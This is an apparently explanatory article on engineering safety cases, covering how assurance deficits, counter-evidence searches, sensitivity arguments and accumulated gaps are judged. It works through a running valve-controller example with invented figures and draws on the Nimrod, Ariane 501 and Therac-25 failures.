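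The detection probability depends on the people who use the method as well as on the method itself. They choose where to look, decide whether a suspicious result is a real problem, and write the report. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a prominent critic of safety cases, which she argues are prone to confirmation bias. Hawkins adds that the problem gets worse if people write the safety case after the system is finished, when they are under pressure to show that it is safe and the design is hard to change.

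Bias can affect both the choice of tests and the interpretation of results. An engineer might test only the inputs the software was designed to handle, or run a good analysis and then dismiss its warnings as false alarms. Suppose the analysis would flag 90% of infinite loops, but the engineer dismisses half of the genuine warnings. The detection probability falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the probability of a remaining loop rises from 2.4% to about 12%. At either detection probability, the safety case would state that control flow analysis found no infinite loops. If the engineer keeps the dismissed warnings, a reviewer can check them.

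The standard example is the Nimrod safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into the loss of the aircraft and the 14 people on board, and published the Nimrod Review in 2009. Hawkins quotes his conclusion that the aircraft would have survived if the people who prepared the safety case had worked with proper skill and care. They trusted the Nimrod's record of about 30 years of successful flying.

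Those 30 years were evidence, like a long run of tests without a failure. They showed that aircraft of this type had seldom been lost under the conditions in which they had flown. They could not rule out a design flaw that would cause a fire only in rare circumstances. A safety case should have included a direct search for such flaws, but confidence in the record made that search seem unnecessary.

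The Nimrod accident shows how badly a safety case can fail, but one accident can't show how often safety cases mislead engineers, or whether another method would have done better. The same people might have overlooked the same flaws while filling in a checklist. Habli and colleagues want researchers to compare safety cases with alternatives. They report that the main study of whether safety cases work relies on published papers and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. A direct comparison would be difficult, because few companies would pay to do the safety work on the same system twice.

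### Making people look

One remedy is for the contract to require a search for counter-evidence. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Defence Standard 00-56, Issue 4, 2007) requires contractors to record and analyse data from the system's use. If the data might refute the safety case, they must find out what is happening, and if the data does refute the case, they must act to keep the system safe. Contractors must also analyse reports of accidents and near misses, including those from similar systems that they or the ministry have experience with, and look for trends as well as individual incidents.

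These duties make it harder to ignore counter-evidence. Including similar systems also raises the detection probability, since a rare fault has more chances to appear. But the duties concern data and reports that reach the contractor, so they offer less protection against a problem that nobody notices. The standard's advice to challenge the safety case and search for counter-evidence is in Part 2, which is non-mandatory guidance. A contractor could therefore have a good system for handling reports without ever asking someone to look for an infinite loop.

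The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), Issue 8 of the same standard, requires the contractor to record evidence that each safety requirement has been met. The contractor should highlight and justify any requirement without this evidence. This makes gaps in the evidence visible but doesn't establish how likely they are to hide a fault. The contractor's safety auditor must be independent of the people being audited, but the audit's main purpose is to check that those people followed the safety management plan. If the plan doesn't include control flow analysis, they can pass the audit without doing it.

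Hawkins would have developers challenge their own argument while they are still writing it. His method has six stages:

1. Develop one level of the safety argument.
2. Look for challenges to that level.
3. Choose a response to each challenge.
4. Carry out the responses, then return to the first stage for the next level.
5. Give the safety case to independent reviewers.
6. Monitor the system in use and update the safety case.

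Developers can respond to a challenge by rebutting it, by changing the system or the argument, or by adding a confidence argument. If the challenge concerns how people will use the system, they can add an argument about its operation. If counter-evidence might appear only in service, they can plan how to monitor for it. For the valve controller, they might record each time the independent timer has to move the valve. A long period with no such events would then be much better evidence than an absence of complaints, because the timer would have detected each hang.

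In his infusion pump example, the developers begin with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. They then challenge their list and find evidence from earlier pumps that patients can have allergic reactions to the materials. They add this hazard to the list and a new claim to the safety argument. They also respond to the more general doubt that the list may be incomplete, with an argument about how they identified hazards and a way for users to report new ones.

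The example also shows that a search can miss something. The 2011 York list of five hazards for an insulin pump included electric shock, but the 2025 list omits it, even after the developers have challenged the list. Hawkins deliberately simplified the example, so it doesn't show that real developers would miss this hazard. But it does show why a reviewer should compare a hazard list with those for similar devices instead of trusting it because somebody challenged it.

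Hawkins writes that checking a level of the argument and finding no significant challenge builds confidence. This too is an argument from ignorance, so it is only as strong as the check. Developers who know the valve software well may think of loops that an outsider would miss, but they may also share the assumptions that led to the fault. Hawkins keeps the independent review partly because outsiders may know of counter-evidence from elsewhere and can question assumptions the developers never wrote down.

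Hawkins also wants developers to keep a record of challenges and their answers, even if they hide it from the main diagram to keep the argument readable. A reviewer can then see what the developers considered and notice if every challenge was easy. He has so far illustrated the method only with the simplified pump, and leaves trials on more complex systems and by independent developers to later work.

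### Lists and forms for recording doubts

Developers who want to challenge their own argument may not know where to start. The taxonomy that Gohar and colleagues published in 2025 is meant to help. They searched 20 years of literature for published safety arguments that included defeaters, added arguments of their own about drones, and ended up with six arguments from ten papers. Two of the researchers independently sorted the defeaters into types and then agreed on seven categories:

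- logical fallacies, such as ignoring counter-evidence;
- problems in the operating context, such as human error or a badly configured monitor;
- problems with the validity of the evidence, such as tests that omit turbulent wind;
- missing, wrong, ambiguous, outdated or inconsistent requirements;
- structural weaknesses, such as a transmitter without a backup;
- deliberate attacks;
- uncertainty, including random variation and dangers that nobody has anticipated.

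A developer of the valve controller who worked through this list might ask whether the tests omit unusual inputs, and then notice the missing loop analysis. The categories could also help in judging how strong the evidence from a search is, because a badly configured monitor or an unrepresentative test lowers the detection probability.

Gohar and colleagues applied their taxonomy to a safety case they were developing for a system that decides whether drones may fly. They found examples for its categories, but they had also used their own work on drones to build the taxonomy, so this was not an independent test. They left user studies to later work, so it is not yet known whether engineers find more defeaters with the taxonomy than without it, or whether they find the important ones. They also warn that fixed categories could make people less imaginative about new kinds of failure.

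Engineers also have to keep a record of each doubt, or defeater, until someone can deal with it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for this in *Defeater Cards*. They drew 16 criteria for good documentation from 46 papers and arranged the form around six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. An engineer records which claim the doubt affects, who raised it and with what expertise, what assumptions it involves, and what would trigger another look. The form also has space for the response, its limitations and any remaining risk.

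One of the two case studies concerns a drone that combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. The safety argument relied on the assumption that using more than one sensor would make detection more reliable. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can make errors worse. The card also records that this problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions and that the proposed fix isn't available on every aircraft. The other case study concerns circuits made from DNA, where the card showed that the safety argument relied on reaction rates from idealised conditions.

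Gohar and colleagues report that many defeaters in the literature were too vague to be useful and amounted to "unless it doesn't work". Filling in a card prompted people to explain how the failure might happen and how much it would matter. This is encouraging, but it is the experience of the people who designed the cards, and they have not yet tested them with other users. They also concede that complete records take considerable time.

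They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers choose or omit defeaters to make a safety case look more robust than it is. For example, a developer could complete 50 careful cards about minor problems and never mention infinite loops. Gohar and colleagues suggest criteria for completeness, outside assessors, and software that extracts possible defeaters from logs and failure histories. Logs would help because they include events that a developer might prefer to leave out, but they cover only the kinds of events that someone set them up to record.

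The cards also have no separate field for a search that found nothing, since each one begins with a doubt that somebody has raised. An author who relies on such a search under CC5 could still use the fields for the method, the people involved and the limitations. For the valve controller, the author might record which tool analysed the loops, how many it could not decide, who reviewed those, and how many infinite loops the tool found out of those the engineers had planted in a copy of the program. The reviewer could use the planted loops to roughly estimate the detection probability, if they resemble the loops programmers create by accident.

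## How can low sensitivity be shown?

In the running example, a good control flow analysis that finds nothing still leaves a 2.4% chance that the valve software contains an infinite loop. The safety case's author could pay for a better analysis, or argue under CC6 that a loop would do little damage because the safety argument has low sensitivity to it.

Hawkins and colleagues leave sensitivity to expert judgement, but it can also be a number. Work out the confidence in the top claim if the doubted assertion is true, and again if the assertion is false. The sensitivity is the difference between the two. If *p* is the probability that the assertion is false, the doubt costs the top claim this much confidence:

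*p* × sensitivity

For the valve controller, the doubted assertion is that the software contains no infinite loop. We assume the top claim is that the valve always reaches a safe position when it needs to, and we ignore all other doubts. Confidence in the top claim is then 100% if there is no loop, and zero if there is a loop and nothing backs up the software. The sensitivity is therefore 100 percentage points, so a 2.4% chance of a loop lowers confidence by the full 2.4 points.

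Now suppose we add the independent timer, which engineers call a watchdog timer, and it fails to catch a loop 5% of the time (another invented figure). Confidence in the top claim is then 95% even if a loop exists, so the sensitivity is five points and the loss of confidence falls to 0.12 points. Of the 820 programs in which the analysis found nothing, 20 contain a loop, and the timer misses one of them.

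The timer lowers the sensitivity of only the top claim. The claim that the software always returns a value is still false if there is a loop.

The 5% is also per hang. If a loop stopped the software 14 times over the controller's life, and the timer's failures were independent, the chance that the timer missed at least one hang would be about 51%. The 0.12% figure holds only if somebody notices the first hang and repairs the software before the next.

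### Revealed before use or contained in use

An author can argue that sensitivity is low because other evidence would reveal the problem before anyone uses the system, or because the design would contain the problem during use. York's insulin pump example relies on testing to reveal a corrupted design document and on built-in checks to limit the effects of a patient's tampering.

If other evidence is supposed to reveal the problem, the probability that it would do so matters, just as it does in a search for counter-evidence. The author should name the test that would fail, because "testing and analysis elsewhere in the argument" is too vague to assess. For example, a test of the pump's largest dose might expose a wrong figure for that dose, but not a wrong figure for battery life.

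The author must also avoid counting the same tests twice. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the word processor corrupted a dose, and that the tests would expose 90% of such errors. Once the pump has passed, the chance of an error is about 0.1%. An author who cites the passed tests under CC5 to get this figure, then again under CC6 as a further safeguard, would claim 0.01%, although the tests justify only the reduction to 0.1%.

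To contain a problem, the protection has to detect it, act in time and leave the system in a safe state. The pump's alarm is useful only if the patient hears it and knows what to do. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes a train with a monitor that applies the brakes if the main computer issues an unsafe command. This protects the train from its own computer, but another train might run into it while it is stopped. The safety case therefore also needs claims that the main computer is reliable enough that the monitor seldom has to apply the brakes.

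Engineers can test containment directly by putting an infinite loop into a copy of the valve software, running it on the real controller, and checking whether the timer moves the valve. But this test shows only how the timer responds to the loops they thought to insert.

### Everything rests on independence

Multiplying 2.4% by 5% assumes that the timer works as well against the remaining loops as it did in the trials. Suppose the timer and the software use the same clock, and the software contains a loop that waits for the clock to reach a certain time. If the clock stops, the loop never ends. The same fault stops the timer from counting, so it never detects that a value is late.

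If the shared clock makes the timer miss half of all loops instead of 5%, the timer misses the loop in ten of the 20 programs that have one, and the chance of an uncaught loop rises from 0.12% to 1.2%. The trials might never reveal this, because a planted loop that doesn't involve the clock leaves the timer running normally.

An author who doesn't know how two protections depend on each other can still work out the limits of their combined effect. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two items of evidence that each provide 49% confidence in a claim. Together they provide 74% if they are independent, but the figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they address exactly the same concerns, to 98%, if they address entirely different ones. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying out the possibilities and investigating further if the result changes much. In the valve controller, the worst possibility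 is that the timer misses every remaining loop, so the chance of an uncaught loop is 2.4%, as if there were no timer. Assuming independence lowers this chance by a factor of 20, so the assumption needs its own evidence, such as a wiring diagram that shows separate clocks and power supplies.

Hawkins and colleagues recognise the problem and want the overall confidence argument to justify any claim that evidence in one place makes up for a gap in another. They also advise checking whether several lines of argument share an assurance deficit, which they compare to a common mode of failure, where one cause disables several components at once. They give no procedure for this check, though their pump example shows why one is needed.

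One argument for low sensitivity is that testing the pump as built provides independent information about its design. Whether it does depends on where the testers got their expected results. Suppose the largest single dose should be 10 units, but a word processor changed this to 100 in the document the engineers used to build the pump. The pump then allows 100 units. If the testers work from the same document, they check that the pump allows 100 units and record a pass, even though both the document and the pump are wrong.

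If the corruption had occurred after the engineers built the pump, the same tests would have exposed it, because the pump would have stopped at 10 units. Testers who took the limit from the original medical requirements would have caught the error in either case. The sensitivity claim therefore also needs a record of which documents the testers used.

The claim about tampering has a similar weakness. The checks that should reveal an alteration are part of the pump that the patient altered. They may work well against someone who changes a dose setting but less well against someone who replaces the pump's software, because the checks are part of that software.

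### Factors that the argument tree does not show

After a safety case had been issued, a piece of test equipment used for it was found to have been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment. Those tests supported claims in many branches of the tree-shaped safety argument, and nothing in the tree connected them. The discovery got Hobbs and colleagues interested in what such trees leave out.

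Their method builds on an ordinary sensitivity analysis. The analyst enters two numbers for each item of evidence: confidence in the item itself (*x*), and how strongly it would support the claim if it were sound (*v*). If each item supports the claim independently, the confidence in the claim is:

1 − (1 − *k*)(1 − *x*₁*v*₁)(1 − *x*₂*v*₂)…

Here *k* is the analyst's confidence in the claim apart from the evidence. A second formula covers claims that must all hold, such as the claims that engineers have identified every hazard and controlled each one. In that formula, *k* is the doubt that would remain even if every lower claim were certain. The analyst applies these formulas up the tree to the top claim, then changes one number at a time to see how much confidence in the top claim changes.

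In their small example, a formal proof and a set of tests both support the claim that an algorithm is correct. The analyst is 90% confident in the test results, but gives them a strength of only 17%, because no practical number of tests could cover all the possible states. The proof would be fully convincing if correct, but no expert has checked it, so confidence in it is 50%. With *k* at zero, the formula gives about 58% confidence in the claim. The definition of sensitivity then gives these results:

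| Item | Confidence in the claim if the item is sound | Confidence if it is worthless | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 58.5% | 50% | 8.5 points |
| Formal proof | 100% | 15.3% | 84.7 points |

The next working day should go to checking the proof. Because the analyst changes one item at a time, this analysis can't detect a problem that affects many items at once. The argument might have low sensitivity to each of twenty test reports and still fail if the same faulty instrument produced them all.

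Hobbs and colleagues therefore attach further details to each item of evidence, including who produced it, who approved it, what equipment they used, how many pages it has, and when its author submitted it and the approver signed it. A program searches these details for suspicious patterns. In one imagined case, an approver signed ten reports between 16:50 and 17:00 on a Friday. When the program finds such a pattern, it simultaneously lowers the confidence in everything that shares the doubtful factor and then recalculates the confidence in the top claim.

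They tried this on a safety case for the train system, with 58 claims, 5 strategies and 42 items of evidence. The program flagged one approval as too fast for a full review because the approver, Jane Green, had signed a 29-page verification report two hours and 52 minutes after its submission. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and doubting all her approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by 67.68%. If this is a relative fall, as their use of ratios suggests, a confidence of 90% would drop to about 29%.

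The second decimal place means little because the result depends on how far the program lowers confidence in each doubtful approval, which the paper doesn't specify. Hobbs and colleagues treat all their confidence levels as starting points for such experiments, not as accurate values. The more important result is that the argument depends heavily on one person. A second engineer can reduce that dependence with little effort by checking a sample of her reviews before the safety case goes to the regulator.

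The train example is realistic but artificial, and Hobbs and colleagues have not yet applied the method to a real or larger safety case. They found it tedious to enter the details by hand, though a company could take most of them from its document control system. They also admit that people could evade the check, for example by leaving a report unread for two days before signing it. The list of possible shared factors is also open-ended, since it could include the supplier of each instrument and that supplier's own suppliers.

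The program can find only the factors that somebody recorded. From the details recorded in the train example, it would find that one person had approved the reports on both the valve software and the timer. It would find that the software and the timer share a clock only if the developers had also recorded which parts of the system each claim depends on.

### When a second line of evidence adds little

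An author can also call sensitivity low because a second, different line of evidence supports the same claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, examined how much confidence this adds. They considered the claim that a system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, supported by two "legs" of evidence: about 4,600 test demands without a failure, and a verification that the system meets its specification.

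The testing leg depends on a correct test oracle, and the verification leg depends on a correct specification. To be cautious, Littlewood and Wright assumed that tests with a wrong oracle never show a failure, however bad the system is, and that every system passes verification against a wrong specification. They then used a Bayesian network to calculate the doubt that remains after both legs succeed.

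Two of their examples give very different results. The last column is the product of the doubts from the two legs, which would be the combined doubt if the legs were independent.

| | Chance the oracle is wrong if the specification is right | Chance the oracle is wrong if the specification is wrong | Doubt after tests alone | Doubt after verification alone | Doubt after both | Product of the two doubts |
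|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 62% | 29% | 12% | 12% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Example B | 12.5% | 50% | 7.4% | 12% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

In example A, the second leg removes almost two-thirds of the doubt. But the inputs make the oracle more likely to be right when the specification is wrong, and one would expect the opposite if the testers worked from the specification. Example B is more plausible in this respect, and there verification reduces the doubt left by the tests only from 7.4% to 6.2%. Other inputs also differ between the two examples, so the link between oracle and specification does not explain the whole difference.

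A further calculation by Littlewood and Wright varies only how the oracle behaves when the specification is wrong. They give the specification an 80% chance of being right and assume that verification against a correct specification makes no mistakes. With the same tests, verification and results, the doubt after both legs is 0.02% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, and 9.8%, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle is always wrong in that case.

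A second leg can even reduce confidence in the claim. In one example, confidence is 80% before any evidence. Successful verification alone raises it to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure alone raise it to 99.96%. Adding the successful verification to those test results lowers confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%.

This happens because a system can pass verification either because it is perfect or because the specification is wrong. In this example, a system has only about a 1% chance of being perfect even if its specification is right. An imperfect system almost never passes verification against a correct specification, but every system passes against a wrong one. A pass therefore raises the chance that the specification is wrong from 0.04% after the tests alone to 3.7%. In this example, a wrong specification also nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, so the tests lose their value as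 well.

Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold such beliefs, including near certainty at the start that the specification is right. Their cautious assumptions may also exaggerate the effect, and they take no position on how often it occurs in practice. They found no example in which adding successful tests to successful verification lowered confidence. In one example, however, the tests raised confidence only from 67.018% to 67.025%, although they would have been useful on their own.

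Two legs therefore deserve much more confidence than one only if they don't depend on the same document or assumption. The valve controller's two legs mostly meet this condition. Control flow analysis doesn't need the test oracle or a detailed specification of the right valve positions to establish that every loop ends, so it avoids the main weakness of the functional tests. Both would still be worthless if the engineers had examined the wrong version of the program.

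### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after its main engine ignition sequence began, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) shows how engineers accepted a gap in their software on grounds much like York's two arguments, before anyone had put them in that form.

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure its orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran at the same time as a backup. They had identical hardware and software. The design was almost unchanged from Ariane 4, an earlier rocket.

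Part of the software aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose once Ariane 5 had lifted off. But it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement from earlier Ariane rockets. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, engineers could restart it without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 would have common software. The Board presumed that engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

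The alignment software calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767, so a larger value would cause an error. The engineers had looked for operations of this kind and found seven variables at risk. They protected four of them but not the other three, which included the horizontal bias.

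They left the three variables unprotected because they wanted to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity and believed that each variable was either physically limited or had a large margin. That belief amounts to what York calls a counter-evidence argument, namely that a value large enough to cause the error was unlikely to occur. It was wrong for the horizontal bias. The Board found no sign that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

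The error had never occurred in flight on Ariane 4 because, on its trajectory, the horizontal bias could not reach the limit during those 40 seconds. Horizontal velocity built up five times faster on Ariane 5, so Ariane 4's record only seemed to support the decision. Even many more Ariane 4 flights would have provided no evidence about this fault.

The backup unit should have kept the sensitivity low, because the main computer could switch to it if the other unit stopped. This works well against random hardware faults. If each unit had a one in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, and the failures were independent, both would fail on one flight in a million. But both units ran the same program and sensed the same motion, so a value that stopped one through a software error was bound to stop the other.

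The backup failed first, 36.7 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence. The active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, and the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned so sharply against the airflow that its boosters began to tear away, which triggered its self-destruct system.

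The conversion error alone would not have destroyed the rocket. The specification also required a unit to shut down its processor after any software error. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced this rule to the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware failures. Shutting down a broken unit and using the healthy one makes sense for those failures, but here the rule shut down two units whose hardware worked.

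Feeding a unit simulated signals for the Ariane 5 trajectory could have revealed the fault before launch, but nobody ran this test because the trajectory was not in the specification. The project also ran many simulations of complete flights. It originally planned to include the real units in them, but in 1992 it replaced the units with software models. One reason was that the units' own tests should already have fully qualified them. Other reasons concerned the precision of the simulated signals and the difficulty of making real equipment fail on demand. The Board accepted these reasons as technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that separate tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated such critical equipment.

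The project's tests were therefore less independent than they looked. The unit's tests followed a specification that omitted the trajectory, and the flight simulations relied on those tests. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory data and reproduced the failure.

Reviewers had little chance of noticing the decision about the three variables. The Board found no justification for it in the source code, and thought the volume of documents had hidden it from outsiders, though not deliberately. An explicit record of the deficit would have given reviewers something to question. Even that might not have been enough, because partners at several contractual levels had already agreed to the decision. The Board also acknowledged that the reviews had successfully handled thousands of other problems, and that such errors are hard to detect.

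The Board recommended switching off the alignment software immediately after lift-off, which would remove this particular fault. It also recommended that sensors keep sending their best available data after an error instead of stopping. This second change lowers sensitivity without assuming that the two units fail independently, because it would help even if the same error affected both at once. The Board also recommended that reviews include people from outside the project, who would examine the substance of the arguments instead of checking that verifications had taken place.

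## Is one of the two arguments enough, and do accepted gaps add up?

The Ariane engineers could point to both an unlikely value and a backup unit, but they still lost the rocket. Safety case authors often have a good argument of only one kind. Hawkins and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether one is enough. Their diagram of the confidence argument includes the note "at least 1-of-2", but they write of the insulin pump that "we need to consider both counter evidence and sensitivity".

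The note can apply only to CC5 and CC6, the only two claims in the diagram that support the same claim. In Goal Structuring Notation, such a note means the author can choose between alternative kinds of support, and here the author can choose separately for each deficit. The author still has to support the other claims. In the pump example, Hawkins and colleagues use both CC5 and CC6 for each of the two deficits they work through.

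The two statements are compatible if an author can consider a claim without arguing for it. The author could then consider both claims and argue only for the better one. But the pattern doesn't require the author to write anything about the other, so a reviewer who finds only CC5 can't tell whether the author judged the sensitivity to be high or never considered it.

### The case for one and the case for both

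In the valve controller, the loss of confidence is the chance of an infinite loop multiplied by the chance that the timer misses it, so it is small if either chance is small enough. The earlier figures of 2.4% and 5% gave a loss of about 0.12%. Without any timer, the author could reach the same figure with an analysis that finds 99.5% of infinite loops instead of 90%. The author could also reach it by assuming that a loop exists and showing that the timer misses only one hang in 820.

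Assuming the worst is attractive because the author doesn't need to estimate something that nobody knows. A rule that always required both arguments would also encourage padding. Hawkins and colleagues wanted to remove material that authors add "just in case", and a weak claim such as "nobody has reported tampering" could easily become that.

The reason to use both arguments is that each factor is a judgement that may be wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two safety cases both claim a loss of 0.12%. The first relies entirely on a very good search for loops, and the second on an ordinary search plus the timer. Suppose also that each judgement has a 10% chance of being mistaken. If the judgement about loops is mistaken, the chance of a loop is still 20%, as it was before the search. If the judgement about the timer is mistaken, the timer catches nothing.

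| | Very good search, no timer | Ordinary search and timer |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Mistakes occur independently | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Both judgements are mistaken together | 2.1% | 2.1% |

The second argument helps because it still offers some protection when the first is wrong, unless one mistake, such as using the wrong version of the program, invalidates both.

One argument is probably enough for a deficit in the fountain's software, but for the reactor valve, a reviewer has good reason to ask for both, and for reasons to think they would not fail together. In either case, an author who relies on one argument should add a sentence about the other, even if only to say that the likelihood is unknown and that they have assumed the fault exists.

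### A safeguard can hide the evidence

An author who offers both arguments has another problem to check for. A safeguard that lowers sensitivity may also hide counter-evidence.

Suppose the timer restarts the software instead of moving the valve to a safe position. After a hang, the valve pauses for a second, the controller carries on, and nobody in the plant notices. The timer has prevented harm, but it has also removed the event from which the engineers would have learned about the loop.

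Suppose also that a loop, if one exists, would hang the software once in 1,000 hours on average, and that the plant has run for 5,000 hours with no reported hangs. The chance of a loop was 20% at the start. The table assumes that somebody notices every hang the timer misses.

| Timer | Chance that an existing loop would have led to a report | Probability of a loop after no reports |
|---|---|---|
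| None | 99% | 0.2% |
| Catches 95% of hangs silently | 22% | 16% |
| Catches 99% of hangs silently | 5% | 19% |
| Catches 95% of hangs and logs each one | 99% | 0.2% |

The better a silent timer works, the weaker a clean record is as evidence about the software. A log solves this problem if somebody reads it. The tampering checks in the pump example are not silent, because they raise an alarm. If those alarms reached the manufacturer, the checks would both lower the sensitivity and make the absence of tampering reports much better evidence.

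People can hide faults too. If an operator stands by to move the valve by hand, which is the kind of restriction the University of York guidance allows, they may correct a stuck valve twenty times without recording it. Before managers withdraw the operator after a good year, they need to know how often the operator stepped in, because the result depended on both the software and the operator.

### Therac-25

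When Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, it removed safeguards that had been hiding a software fault. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, 1993) reconstructs the case. The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as high, and a turntable had to place the right equipment between the beam and the patient. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients in the United States and Canada received massive overdoses.

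An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL chose not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software for protection. It also reused some software from its older machines.

Two of the overdoses occurred at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. Each time, the operator had selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator finished the correction within that time, part of the software did not register it. The patient then received the high-current beam without the equipment that should have been in its path.

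After news of this fault spread, a physicist at the University of Chicago also found it in the Therac-20. Whenever a new class of students began using that machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble disappeared for months. New students made more mistakes at the keyboard and corrected them in unusual ways. The fault had been only a nuisance because the protective circuits had kept the beam off each time.

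In York's terms, the Therac-20 had very low sensitivity to the fault because of its interlocks. The interlocks also made the counter-evidence look like an electrical problem. A long record of treatments without an overdose was therefore good evidence that the software and interlocks were safe together, but almost no evidence that the software was safe alone. The record no longer applied once AECL built a machine without those interlocks.

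AECL's March 1983 safety analysis did not fill the gap. AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any residual software errors out of the analysis. In effect, it named a deficit and then ignored it, without arguing either that such errors were unlikely or that they would do little harm. The analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, but Leveson and Turner found no justification for the figure.

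Reports from hospitals could have corrected the mistake. AECL investigated the July 1985 overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, but could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position, redesigned that part of the machine, and claimed the machine was now at least five orders of magnitude safer. When the first patient in Tyler was injured in March 1986, the company told the hospital that it knew of no overexposures from the Therac-25, although it had already dealt with suspected overdoses in Hamilton and Yakima, Washington.

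The machine's messages were of little help because there were so many. The machine often stopped and displayed "malfunction" with a number, and operators had learned to press a key and continue. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 malfunctions of one type on some days. A log of the valve controller's timer could become just as useless if the timer often tripped while the software was working correctly.

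Leveson and Turner found many other failings, including poor software engineering and inadequate investigation of the accidents, so the loss of the interlocks is only part of the explanation.

### Forty small gaps

The York pattern addresses deficits one at a time. An author with forty of them writes forty copies of CC4, and a reviewer may find every copy convincing. Suppose that each deficit costs the top claim as much confidence as the possible loop behind the timer, which is one part in 820, or about 0.12%. The chance that at least one of the forty doubts is justified and defeats the claim is at most:

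40/820 ≈ 4.9%

If the doubts are independent, the chance is slightly lower:

1 − (1 − 1/820)⁴⁰ ≈ 4.8%

The first figure is an upper limit no matter how the doubts are connected, because adding probabilities may count the same event twice but never leaves one out. But it depends on the forty individual estimates being right.

Hawkins and colleagues recognise that overall confidence can be harder to argue than confidence in each part. They compare this to risk, where showing that each hazard is acceptable doesn't show that the total risk is. Yet their overall confidence argument has only three branches, for inferences, evidence and context, and none contains a claim about the combined effect of the accepted deficits. Anyone using the pattern would have to add one.

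Adding up the deficits also fails if the author of each argument assumes that the rest of the system works. Suppose nobody has tested the timer in the cold, and there is a 10% chance that it will not work at all at this plant. The software's author accepts the possible loop because the timer would catch it, and the timer's author accepts the missing cold test because the software is unlikely to hang. With both gaps open, the timer has a 14.5% chance of missing a hang (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), so the chance of an uncaught loop is about 0.35%. That is almost three times what the software's author reported, and the timer's author may have reported no loss.

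The valve example shows why Menon and colleagues require approval across the whole system when measures elsewhere justify accepting a software deficit. For each safeguard, someone has to list all the deficits that depend on it.

In their 2022 report on Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby derive a limit for the doubt in a whole safety case. They distinguish three ways in which a claim with an apparently good argument might still be false. A step may not be deductive because a case is missing from it, as with the third fault in a system that tolerates two. An item of evidence may be misleading. Or a step may be valid in general but not apply to this system. They take these possibilities in turn and pessimistically assume each time that if the doubt is justified, the claim is false. The result is a sum:

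P(claim is false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

"Interior" means the reasoning steps between the evidence and the top claim. The limit holds only if the authors have identified all the residual doubts and the argument's structure has already been checked. Software can do the structural check.

Bloomfield and Rushby also advise authors to separately record any small doubt that recurs across the evidence. Otherwise, an author might lower confidence in each of 200 items by a fraction of a percent because the person who reviewed them is fallible. Each reduction looks harmless, so nobody notices the combined effect.

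The sum becomes useless when the list of deficits is long. A thousand deficits at one in 820 add up to 122%, which is a valid upper limit but doesn't help the reviewer. This is one reason Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend adding doubts for general use. For a few dozen small deficits, the sum is still a good guide, as the figures of 4.9% and 4.8% show.

Their rule of thumb for minor doubts, that ten might be acceptable but not a hundred, fits the valve figures well, since ten deficits add up to 1.2% and a hundred to 12%. The Clarissa software lets users label each open defeater by severity and see how many are in each category. These counts can mislead, though, if the doubts in a category differ greatly in size.

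A project could instead set an allowance for the total. An allowance of 2% would cover sixteen of these deficits but not a seventeenth, even though it is no worse than the others. Whether a deficit is acceptable therefore depends partly on what the project has already accepted. Developers should review the whole list before they refuse the seventeenth, since a deficit they accepted earlier may be easier to close.

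### Who accepts a gap, and when to look again

Whoever accepts a deficit has to be able to see the whole list of deficits, which rules out a supplier acting alone. The developers know each gap best, but they also pay for closing it, so there is good reason to have someone else decide whether to accept the gaps they propose.

Bloomfield and Rushby assign the two roles to developers and assessors. Assessors review the safety case without repeating the developers' work, though they may commission analyses of their own. If they raise a doubt and the developers' informal answer does not convince them, each side can write out an argument for its position and attach it to the case.

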